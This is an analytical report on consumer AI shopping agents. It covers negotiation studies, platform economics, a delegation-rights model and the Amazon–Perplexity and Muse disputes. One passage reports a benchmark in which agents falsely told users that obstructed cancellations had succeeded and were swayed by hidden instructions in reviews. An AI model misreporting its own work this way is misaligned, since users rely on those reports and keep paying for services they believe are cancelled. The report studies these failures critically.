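Agents may also have to choose between offers from other agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which every customer and business has an agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for an order. The customers, restaurants and building contractors were invented, which let the researchers calculate how good each deal was for the customer.

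The best models came close to the optimal result for customers when the search system worked perfectly, but did much worse in larger markets. Every model also showed a severe bias towards the first proposal it received. The researchers estimate that this bias made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as offering better quality. They also tested manipulation by businesses and found weaknesses across the models.

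A customer's main reason to send her own agent is that it can compare several companies. An agent that accepts the first reasonable offer loses much of that benefit, and she may do little better than by opening one company's app. Providers could probably reduce the problem with ordinary software that collects several offers and shuffles them before passing them to the model. Bansal and colleagues tested models available in 2025, so newer agents may be less quick to accept, but the bias toward first offers was too large to assume that it has gone.

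### Bargaining with a stronger model

When both sides have agents, the price may depend on which side has the better one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had different models negotiate consumer purchases as buyers and sellers. They found that some models got much better deals for their users than others, and called such bargaining "an inherently imbalanced game".

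*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations over supply-chain contracts between businesses, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some negotiations set a stronger model against a weaker one from the same family. The study concludes that a firm using one of the weaker models needs software to check that each deal is profitable, while the stronger models need less monitoring. An ordinary customer is unlikely to have such a check unless her provider builds one.

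The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent received a budget of $100, posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting its user. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

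Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

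The people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Shown both results side by side without knowing which model had produced which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A customer in an ordinary negotiation sees only one result, so she would have even less information for judging how well her model did.

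Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't make up for a weaker model. Employees who did so didn't sell more or pay less, and they sold at higher prices only because they had set higher asking prices.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who were trading with colleagues, and some of them wanted to seem generous. A business would have more reason to press for a good price, and it could choose a strong model and test it on thousands of negotiations. The customer's model may depend on which plan she pays for. But many shops and airlines don't haggle, and an agent's bargaining skill hardly matters when the price is fixed. Anthropic has since released more capable models than Opus 4.5, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily remove the gap, because the other side could use it too.

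### Is a customer's own agent better aligned?

Shahidi and colleagues predicted that a customer's own agent would be "perfect (or at least better)" aligned with her preferences. The experiments give some support to the weaker claim, that it would be better aligned, if the firm supplying the agent has nothing to gain from her choice. In Salvi and colleagues' study, models that were not instructed to persuade hardly influenced which books people chose, even when the sponsored books came first.

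Some providers do have something to gain. OpenAI has started to show adverts in ChatGPT, as Wu and colleagues note. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of adverts in a chatbot that the public uses. It found that ChatGPT shows adverts below its answers and keeps the two separate. That is much closer to a sponsored slot on a search page than to a model instructed to persuade. Customers would have reason to worry if adverts began to affect the answers.

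The claim that a customer's own agent is "perfect" is much harder to defend. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested agents that had no sponsor and took all their standing instructions from the user. Each agent was given a task, such as booking a flight or switching phone plans, a record of the user's past preferences, some personal details and a few rules. It had to buy the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, share only what the service needed, ask before sharing certain details and report truthfully what it had done. The simulated platform was designed to interfere, for example with a sponsored listing at the top, a countdown or a pre-ticked box for an extra.

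Across 17 models with published weights, the agent got everything right in 2 to 82 percent of tasks. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the right option 90 percent of the time. A simple rule-based program got everything right in every task without asking any unnecessary questions, so the tasks were possible. Better agents tended to interrupt the user less. Agents that asked many unnecessary questions still failed to ask some of the necessary ones.

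Sponsored listings and countdowns made little difference to these agents. Forms that asked for unnecessary details reduced success by 14 percentage points, and reviews that contained hidden instructions reduced it by 8. Liu points out that another benchmark, CAVEAT, found much larger effects from sponsored listings and preselected extras. The two studies used different wording and different imitation shops, so it is hard to say which is closer to a real shopping site.

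When asked to cancel a service, agents running on four of the models accepted discounts or pauses that the platform offered instead. No agent did so if the user had said in advance that she didn't want any offers to stay. In 184 of the 440 cases where an agent failed to complete an obstructed cancellation, it told the user that it had succeeded, so she would keep paying for a service she thought she had cancelled.

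Liu's scoring is strict, since one unnecessary personal detail counts as a failure even if the purchase was right. He also tested none of the leading closed models and switched reasoning off or kept it low, so the agents most customers use would probably do better. Researchers could make the missing comparison by giving the same tasks to companies' assistants, with the platform's own instructions in the system prompt.

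## Why do companies admit, limit or block customers' agents?

A customer's own agent can help her only at companies that allow it, as Southwest does but United doesn't. An outside agent can bring a company new customers but also reduce its income. Whether the company gains or loses overall depends largely on how it makes money.

### What a company gains and loses

An airline can win a booking from a customer who has never flown with it if her agent searches its flights along with those of other airlines. The airline doesn't have to advertise to her first, and the agent provider pays for the computing that answers her questions.

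This reach is worth less to a company whose customers would have come anyway. Suppose a shop earns £6 on each order and another £2 from the adverts a customer sees before buying. Customers who send agents see no adverts. Out of 100 orders from agents, the shop gains £6 on each one it would otherwise have lost to a competitor and loses £2 on each of the rest. It makes more money overall only if more than 25 of the 100 orders are new. A little-known shop may well get that many, but a shop where most people already start their search probably won't.

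Advertising isn't the only possible loss. The table lists the main ones, with something a company could do about each short of a ban.

| What the company may lose | How an outside agent causes the loss | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income | The customer doesn't look at the page | Ask the provider for a fee or commission |
| Data on behaviour | The company sees a search and an order, but not what the customer considered and rejected | Require its own panel inside the agent's app |
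| Steering | The agent can drop the company's own brands and optional extras | Show its offers in that panel |
| Server capacity | The agent may open many pages for each purchase | Limit how many requests an agent can make |
| Signs of fraud | An honest agent can look like a thief's software | Accept only signed requests and recheck payments |
| Staff time | The customer complains to the shop about her agent's mistake | Require a final confirmation and keep records |

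Agents could add considerable load, because one agent may check several shops before it buys anything, and in Wadi and Ma's experiment agents inspected more products than people did. Technical limits address load, fraud and complaints fairly directly. A company worried mainly about advertising, data or steering customers will instead want money or control over the screen, so its demands are a clue to its motives.

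### What Amazon earns by hosting its own assistant

Amazon has more to lose from customers' agents than most companies do. In September 2026 it asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, Meta's new agent, and then blocked Muse from the site. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

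Amazon wants customers to use Alexa for Shopping, which combines its assistant Rufus with Alexa. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million people used it in the year to autumn 2026, and that its American users spend 50 percent more per order than customers who don't use it. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported a similar statistic from Amazon, that Rufus users were 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase than other shoppers. Neither comparison shows that the assistant caused the difference. Someone choosing a washing machine has more reason to ask questions than someone reordering toothpaste, and would spend more with or without an assistant.

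A better measure would be the sales that Amazon wouldn't have made without Rufus. In its results for 2025, Amazon (2026) put these at nearly $12 billion a year but didn't explain how it calculated the figure. If the figure is right, it equals about 2 percent of Amazon's $588 billion in net sales outside its cloud business. The comparison is rough because the $12 billion may include the full price of items sold by outside sellers, while net sales include only Amazon's fees on those items.

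Advertising is worth much more to Amazon. It brought in over $70 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, according to the company's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). In the third quarter, advertisers spent $19.64 billion, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The two segments that include Amazon's shops and advertising had operating income of $10.3 billion that quarter (Amazon, 2026). Without the advertising revenue, and with the same costs, they would have lost more than $9 billion. Shopping agents threaten only part of this advertising revenue, since some adverts run during films and sports broadcasts, but the calculation shows why Amazon would want people to keep looking at its pages.

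Outside agents don't seem to have done much damage to Amazon's advertising business yet. Its growth slowed from 22 percent at the end of 2025 to 11 percent in the third quarter, but Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale into the previous quarter in most large countries. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that outside agents hadn't caused the slowdown. This is plausible, because few people shop through them so far. Jassy called the experience "still not great, nor more convenient" than going straight to a retailer. In commercial terms, the block on Muse looks like a precaution against later losses.

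When the block began, Bishop (2026) asked in *Amazon's fight with Meta* how money would change hands between platforms and agents. Two months later, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the companies were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search as the key issues. The talks suggest that Amazon might admit the agent on the right commercial terms. They don't prove that the security concerns were a pretext, since a deal could also cover how Muse logs in and what it stores. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, but Jassy said in October that he expected to work with general-purpose agents.

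Amazon is more open when the agent is its own or works for its sellers. Rufus can buy from other online stores through its Buy For Me feature, which makes it an outside agent to those stores. Three days after the news of the Muse block, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced a plugin that lets sellers use their Amazon data in outside AI tools, including a test version for Anthropic's Claude. Software that helps sellers with tasks such as restocking doesn't let shoppers bypass adverts.

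### Are the largest platforms bound to resist?

Lin and colleagues expect this sort of resistance from any "superplatform", their term for a service that is the main gateway to many other firms' goods or information and controls the traffic and money that pass through it. Their examples are Google in search and Amazon in shopping.

A superplatform decides what people see, so it can sell the most prominent positions to advertisers. It also records how people respond and uses this to target adverts better. An agent weakens both sources of income, because the customer no longer looks at the page and the agent provider has the fullest record of what she wanted and chose. In time, advertisers may pay the provider instead of the platform.

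A platform can build its own agent, but Lin and colleagues think this won't be enough. A ride-hailing firm's agent can book the customer a taxi from the airport, but it can't check her flight and hotel first without other companies' data. If she gives the whole trip to a general agent, the ride-hailing firm's agent becomes one supplier among several. Charging for data doesn't keep out agents that click through the ordinary website either. Lin and colleagues predict that a platform may then find it rational to disrupt outside agents, but they don't recommend it.

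Their evidence that agents are already drawing people away is thin. They note that Google's share of the search market fell below 90 percent for the first time since 2015. But such figures usually compare search engines only with one another, so Google's share would fall if people switched to Bing but might not change if they switched to ChatGPT.

A platform with enough data about its customers might not need to resist their agents. Jassy makes roughly this case for Alexa for Shopping, which already has a customer's past purchases, address and payment details. Lin and colleagues reply that agents will gather data across many platforms, while each platform collects less and less about what its customers do. This is convincing for an address or a card number, which a customer can easily give her agent. Ten years of purchase history is harder to move, so it may give the platform a longer-lasting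 advantage.

Lin and colleagues are also inconsistent about the strength of their conclusion. In their main argument, they call resistance a rational "and perhaps inevitable" choice. When they answer critics who expect platforms and agents to cooperate, they make a weaker claim that fits events better, calling disruption a possible outcome but "not an inevitable one".

### Companies that opened up

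Turkish Airlines and Southwest both let customers search their flights through outside agents, but these cases are weak tests of Lin and colleagues' argument. The airlines sell their own seats and earn the fare whoever finds the flight. They also aren't superplatforms as Lin and colleagues define the term, so both cases are consistent with the argument.

Walmart is a better test because, like Amazon, it sells advertising and hosts outside sellers. After a disappointing trial of ChatGPT's checkout, it kept using ChatGPT to reach shoppers but took back control of the basket, the login and the display. Lin and colleagues allow for this in their reply to critics, saying that a platform can cooperate with an agent on payment and delivery while competing with it over who ranks the products and who keeps the customer. But it is hard to describe Walmart as compelled to keep agents out.

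Google has interests on both sides. Its search business depends on advertising, yet it helped to create a standard for buying through agents. It also supplies an agent, Gemini, so it can recover as an agent provider some of what it loses as a search engine. Amazon is in a similar position with Buy For Me. It also earns money from other agent providers, since its third-quarter results list new cloud agreements with Meta and OpenAI.

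United's choice is hard to explain by advertising alone, because Southwest also sells seats and made the opposite choice. United may care more about fraud and complaints, or it may want to sell upgrades on its own screens.

On this evidence, a company is more likely to block agents if customers already come to it directly, it earns a lot from the page itself, and it has its own assistant to promote. A company that needs new customers and earns its money on the sale has more reason to admit agents. However, the cases are few and recent, and companies can change their policies quickly.

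### How a veto affects investment

A company's power to block agents also affects whether anyone builds them. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies this with an economic model of a customer, an agent provider and a platform, and asks who should decide whether a customer may use her account through an agent.

The right they have in mind covers only how the customer uses her account. She can withdraw it at any time. The agent acts in her name and can do nothing in the account that she couldn't do herself. The right doesn't entitle the agent's provider to enter the platform for its own purposes, collect data in bulk or get around security checks.

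In the model, events happen in this order:

1. A rule settles who controls the agent's access.
2. The three parties invest. The customer sets up her preferences, the provider adapts its agent to the platform and makes it safer, and the platform improves its logins, fraud checks and servers.
3. They bargain over the value they can create together.
4. They do the work and collect their shares.

By the time a shop and an agent provider bargain, neither can recover what it has already invested. A provider that has spent a year adapting its agent to one shop can't use most of that work elsewhere, so the shop can threaten to block the agent unless the provider gives it a larger share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up. A provider that anticipates it will invest less, or not at all.

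Zhang and Xu divide the value with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins. For the agent provider, the share is

$$\varphi_A = \frac{2V + v_{UA} + v_{AP} - 2v_{UP}}{6}$$

Here *V* is the value all three create together, minus any harm the agent causes. The other terms are what two parties can achieve without the third: $v_{UA}$ for the customer (or user) and the agent provider, $v_{AP}$ for the provider and the platform, and $v_{UP}$ for the customer and the platform. $v_{UP}$ includes ordinary shopping on the platform's own pages.

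Zhang and Xu compare three rules, which change only $v_{UA}$:

- Under platform control, the platform can block the agent, so the customer and provider can achieve nothing without its consent and $v_{UA}$ is zero.
- Under user control, the customer has a protected right to send her agent, so $v_{UA}$ is positive.
- Under certified delegation, $v_{UA}$ is positive if the agent meets a safety standard and zero if it doesn't.

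The provider's share rises by one-sixth of any increase in $v_{UA}$, so the provider has more reason to invest when the platform can't shut its agent out.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Zhang and Xu's. Suppose a customer, an agent provider and a platform can create value of 90 together, but the provider must first spend 35 on its agent. To begin with, no two of them can create any value without the third.

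Under platform control, the value of 90 appears only when all three parties have joined. Each party joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 30. The agent would cost the provider 35, leaving it with a loss of 5, so it doesn't invest and nobody gets any of the 90.

Suppose the customer now has a right to send her agent, and she and the provider can create 60 without the platform's consent, perhaps by using its ordinary website. The table shows what each party adds in each order.

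| Order of joining | Customer adds | Provider adds | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, provider, platform | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Customer, platform, provider | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Provider, customer, platform | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Provider, platform, customer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform, customer, provider | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Platform, provider, customer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The provider gets 40, which leaves it with 5 after its costs, so it invests. The threat to work without the platform improves the customer's and the provider's bargaining position even if they don't carry it out, so the parties still create 90 together.

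Suppose also that the agent causes 20 of harm to other people, for instance by exposing messages they sent to the customer. The provider could prevent this by spending another 4, but it has no financial reason to, because the harm falls on people outside the bargain. The precaution would raise the net value from 90 − 35 − 20 = 35 to 90 − 35 − 4 = 51.

Certified delegation would protect the agent's access only if the provider took the precaution. The provider would spend 39 and receive 40, so it would still gain 1.

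| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's share if it invests | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Provider's costs if it invests | 35 | 35 | 39 |
| What the provider does | Doesn't invest | Invests without the precaution | Invests with the precaution |
| Harm to others | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Net value | 0 | 35 | 51 |

### When each rule does best

Platform control works best when the agent is dangerous and nobody can make it safe. If the harm in the example were 60 and no precaution existed, user control would produce a net loss of 5, so it would be better to let the platform block the agent.

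User control is the best option when the harm is small or when checking agents costs more than it saves. In the example, certification adds 16 to the net value, so it isn't worthwhile if the checks cost more than that. Who pays also matters, because the provider has only 1 left after taking the precaution, and a certification fee of 2 would stop it from investing. Certified delegation therefore needs a precaution that works and an inspector who can verify it cheaply.

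These results assume, among other things, that the parties have no binding agreement in advance. If the platform could promise the provider 40 before the provider invested, on condition that it took the precaution, the provider would accept. The platform and the customer would share the other 50, and the net value would be 51 under platform control as well. Large firms sign contracts of this kind. Hold-up is a bigger problem for a small provider that relies on a platform's general terms, which the platform can change after the provider has spent its money.

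The example also assumes that outsiders bear the harm. In Zhang and Xu's model, the harm reduces the value that the three parties share, so the provider bears a third of it. With the numbers above, its share would be about 6.7, so it would spend 4 on the precaution even without a certificate. A law that made the provider pay for all the harm would have the same effect.

A good company-hosted assistant weakens an outside provider's incentive to build an agent. Suppose the customer and the platform could already create value of 30 with the platform's own assistant. The outside agent would still be worth building, because it would add 60 at a cost of 35. But the provider would receive only 20 under platform control and 30 under user control, both less than its cost, so it wouldn't invest. A protected right of access may therefore not be enough to get an agent built for a platform like Amazon's.

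User control could move the hold-up problem from the provider to the platform if the platform also has to invest before the bargaining, but Zhang and Xu's formulas largely rule this out. If the platform needed to spend 15 on new tools and fraud checks, for example, it would do so for a share of 30 but not for a share of 10. In the formulas, the customer's right reduces the platform's total share but doesn't directly reduce what it earns from investing a little more, so the platform keeps investing.

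The best rule will also vary between services. Zhang and Xu think user control suits settings where most of the value comes from the customer's preparation and the agent's skill, such as comparing products across many sellers. They think the case for platform control is stronger in closed social networks, and use the dispute between WeChat and the Chinese agent Doubao as their example. An agent that summarises a customer's messages also reads what her friends wrote, without their consent.

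### What the simulations add

Zhang and Xu also simulated the three rules. They describe the results as illustrative because they chose the input values to show how the model works rather than estimating them from a real platform. The dollar amounts they give for an "Amazon–Perplexity" case therefore aren't estimates of that dispute's actual costs.

In the main simulation, platform control wastes 19.5 percent of the value that ideal investment would produce, user control 17.5 percent and certified delegation 9.5 percent. User control alone raises the provider's investment only from 1.01 to 1.08, while certified delegation raises it to 1.96, slightly above the ideal of 1.89. Most of the improvement therefore comes from forcing the provider to invest rather than from protecting it against a block.

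This result depends heavily on the model's use of a single number for all of the provider's spending, with a higher number making the agent both safer and more useful. A safety standard in the model therefore automatically produces a better shopping agent. In practice, a provider could spend heavily on keeping records and limiting requests without making its agent any better at finding products. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also report that the best standard in the simulation is stricter than the provider would choose on its own, so somebody might have to subsidise compliance.

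With the main settings, user control came out slightly ahead of platform control, even in the social-network example. Platform control came out ahead in 46 percent of the combinations in a separate test, but only after Zhang and Xu raised the basic level of risk and assumed that just 15 percent of the provider's investment went to security.

Some of Zhang and Xu's published figures are inconsistent. Their formula gives an output of about 16.8 at the ideal investments they report, but their table lists 12.39. The risk under certified delegation is 0.0305 in the text and 0.020 in the table. The direction of the results is more dependable than their size. Providers invested less under platform control than under user control in all 14 variants of the model, and certified delegation did best in 13. But the variants mostly change the model's numbers and keep its structure, so they don't test the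 assumptions about contracts or the two kinds of investment.

### How certified delegation would work

Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, an agent would have to act only with the customer's explicit permission and stop when the customer withdrew it. The agent would also have to keep records of its actions, limit its requests and collect only the data it needed. A platform couldn't refuse an agent that met these requirements merely because it was software. The platform could still suspend an agent that broke them, but it would have to give evidence and allow an appeal.

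The requirements would depend on the task. A certificate for comparing products wouldn't allow an agent to pay for them, and one for summarising messages wouldn't allow it to send any. This seems sensible because a bad comparison wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken payment may be hard to reverse.

These conditions address load, security and complaints much better than lost advertising. Muse could meet every one of them and still take shoppers past Amazon's sponsored listings. Amazon would then have to either admit Muse and bear the loss or negotiate a fee. Zhang and Xu's model allows for payments to the platform but doesn't specify their size. If the platform could set the fee freely, it could keep certified agents out by charging a high one.

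The choice of who issues the certificates would also matter. A platform knows its own systems and patterns of fraud best, but it may have a conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, would be judging Muse while promoting its own Alexa for Shopping. A government agency would not have that conflict, but it might update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public supervision when the platform competes with the agent. Even with independent auditors, Meta, Google and OpenAI could afford an expensive audit far more easily than a small provider or a customer who runs her own agent.

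## Can a company lawfully keep a customer's agent out?

Certified delegation is only a proposal. American customers have no general legal right to use their accounts through an agent, so a company can usually turn away any agent it recognises. The law is less clear on what the company can do about an agent that gets in anyway. Most of the answer so far comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. An appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, largely because of whose computer connects to Amazon when Perplexity's agent shops there.

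### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet came out in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the firm's AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's shop. Customers used the Assistant there anyway. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it.

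Amazon's main objection was that the Assistant didn't identify itself. A browser sends every website a "user-agent string", short text that names the browser. Amazon wanted this text to indicate when the Assistant was active, which would also have let Amazon block it. Customer Experience Dive reported Amazon's allegation that Perplexity was instead disguising Comet as Google Chrome. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon's first successful block. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents in Amazon's shop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

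Amazon sued Perplexity four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon didn't believe in people's "right to hire labor" and, according to Insurance Journal (2025), cared more about showing them adverts.

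On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. In her view, Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by counting the time its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

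The ban never took effect. Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, to intervene, and the court put the order on hold within that time (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). At the hearing in June, one appeals judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to this technology (Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026)).

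### How Comet's Assistant works

Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but the AI that decides what to click runs on Perplexity's servers. If she asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, this happens:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it on her computer, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
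3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as which product to open.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

These steps repeat until the Assistant has finished. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages but never request a page from Amazon themselves. The appeal judges took their clearest description of this process from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and three other organisations. The judges found both companies' accounts consistent with it.

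Perplexity says that customers' login details stay on their devices. But a screenshot of an account page could still show a home address or past orders, and Chesney found that private account information did reach Perplexity's servers. The appeal judges didn't dispute this. Their decision was about who enters Amazon's computers, so it doesn't establish that the Assistant keeps customers' data private.

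### Why the judges held that the customer enters Amazon

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so the panel had to decide whether Perplexity or the customer was the one accessing the computer.

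Smith drew the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder. The panel held that Perplexity didn't enter Amazon's servers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions; the customer entered them, with the Assistant's help.

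Amazon had argued that the customer does little more than ask for a product, such as a kettle, and that Perplexity's servers determine which links the Assistant follows. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without making Apple an intruder.

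Neither comparison settles the matter. In *Van Buren*, the police officer had undoubtedly entered the database himself, and the dispute was over whether he had exceeded his rights there. The case therefore helps to define entry but doesn't show who enters when one firm's software acts for someone else. A person who steers a robot around a warehouse by remote control has arguably entered the warehouse in every way that matters to its owner. The panel allowed for something like this by leaving open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that gave Perplexity itself entry.

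The panel's stronger argument rested on the CFAA being mainly a criminal statute. Courts resolve real ambiguities in such statutes in favour of the defendant, even in a civil case. If Perplexity's access to Amazon's computers were a crime, customers who asked the Assistant to shop there might be guilty of helping to commit it. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using a browser.

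Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, but the panel's reasoning on it is less convincing. The California law also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to cause clicks that reach Amazon. The panel accepted that the California definition might be broader, but briefly concluded that the customer was still the person responsible.

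### The difficulty with *Power Ventures*

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. One of its promotions sent messages to users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, but Power carried on. The court held Power liable even though the users had agreed to its actions. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's analysis from before the appeal ruling, draws the general rule that a platform can revoke an outside firm's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

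Comet's case looks similar. Its users consented, Amazon sent a letter, and Perplexity carried on. But in 2016 the judges had argued about whether Power had permission, and had assumed that Power itself was accessing Facebook. Their description implied that Power had reached Facebook's servers. Smith could therefore leave the rule about permission in place and hold that Perplexity didn't need permission because it had never reached Amazon's servers.

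This is a narrow distinction, and Amazon challenged it. According to MLex (2026), Amazon asked the court on 18 August to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision and hadn't deferred to Chesney's findings of fact. Amazon also said that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). McCarthy, who had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), but noted that it didn't overturn *Power Ventures*, as some people had hoped it would.

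### What the judges left undecided

Smith wrote that the panel was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel decided what "access" meant in two statutes, for one product, on the evidence filed so far. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law (civil wrongs other than breach of contract), or whether Amazon's other evidence met the rest of the CFAA's requirements. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

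The ruling also concerned a temporary order. The panel held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, but it didn't decide them and sent the case back to Chesney's court. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow its ruling.

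Some coverage has therefore overstated the result. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, tells retailers and publishers that they now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Cooley (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, says more accurately that the ruling potentially gives AI developers some protection.

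The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option. The judges considered this harm rather abstract, and thought it unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse experience when they had chosen to use it. On security, Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks he described. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. A company with better evidence, such as records of agents placing fraudulent orders, might do better on this point, but it would still have to show that the provider had accessed its computers.

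### The block on Muse

Ten days after the court refused to rehear the case, Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up, first reported by Bishop, saying that access by an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The panel's footnote had left open an objection based on the terms customers accept.

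Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, lists Amazon's objections:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the shop.
- Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- Muse scrapes data from customers' accounts.
- Muse bypasses Amazon's personalisation, so customers see products that take no account of their shopping history.

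Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because whatever a customer shares goes into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block.

Both companies could be right about the passwords. If Meta keeps them in a vault outside the model, it is storing Amazon customers' login details, as Amazon says, but the passwords never reach the model. Amazon might still reasonably object to another firm holding so many of its customers' passwords, because someone could break into the vault. Amazon could remove the need for a vault by offering access tokens, but it would then be letting the agents in.

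The complaint about personalisation is different. A customer who wants recommendations based on her Amazon history can open Amazon. If she sends an agent instead, she may prefer recommendations based on what she told the agent. Amazon has commercial reasons to prefer its own recommendations.

### The new accusation against Perplexity

On 21 September, the day after the Muse block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by how Perplexity's own servers behaved. Constantin describes both the filing and the Muse block as relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

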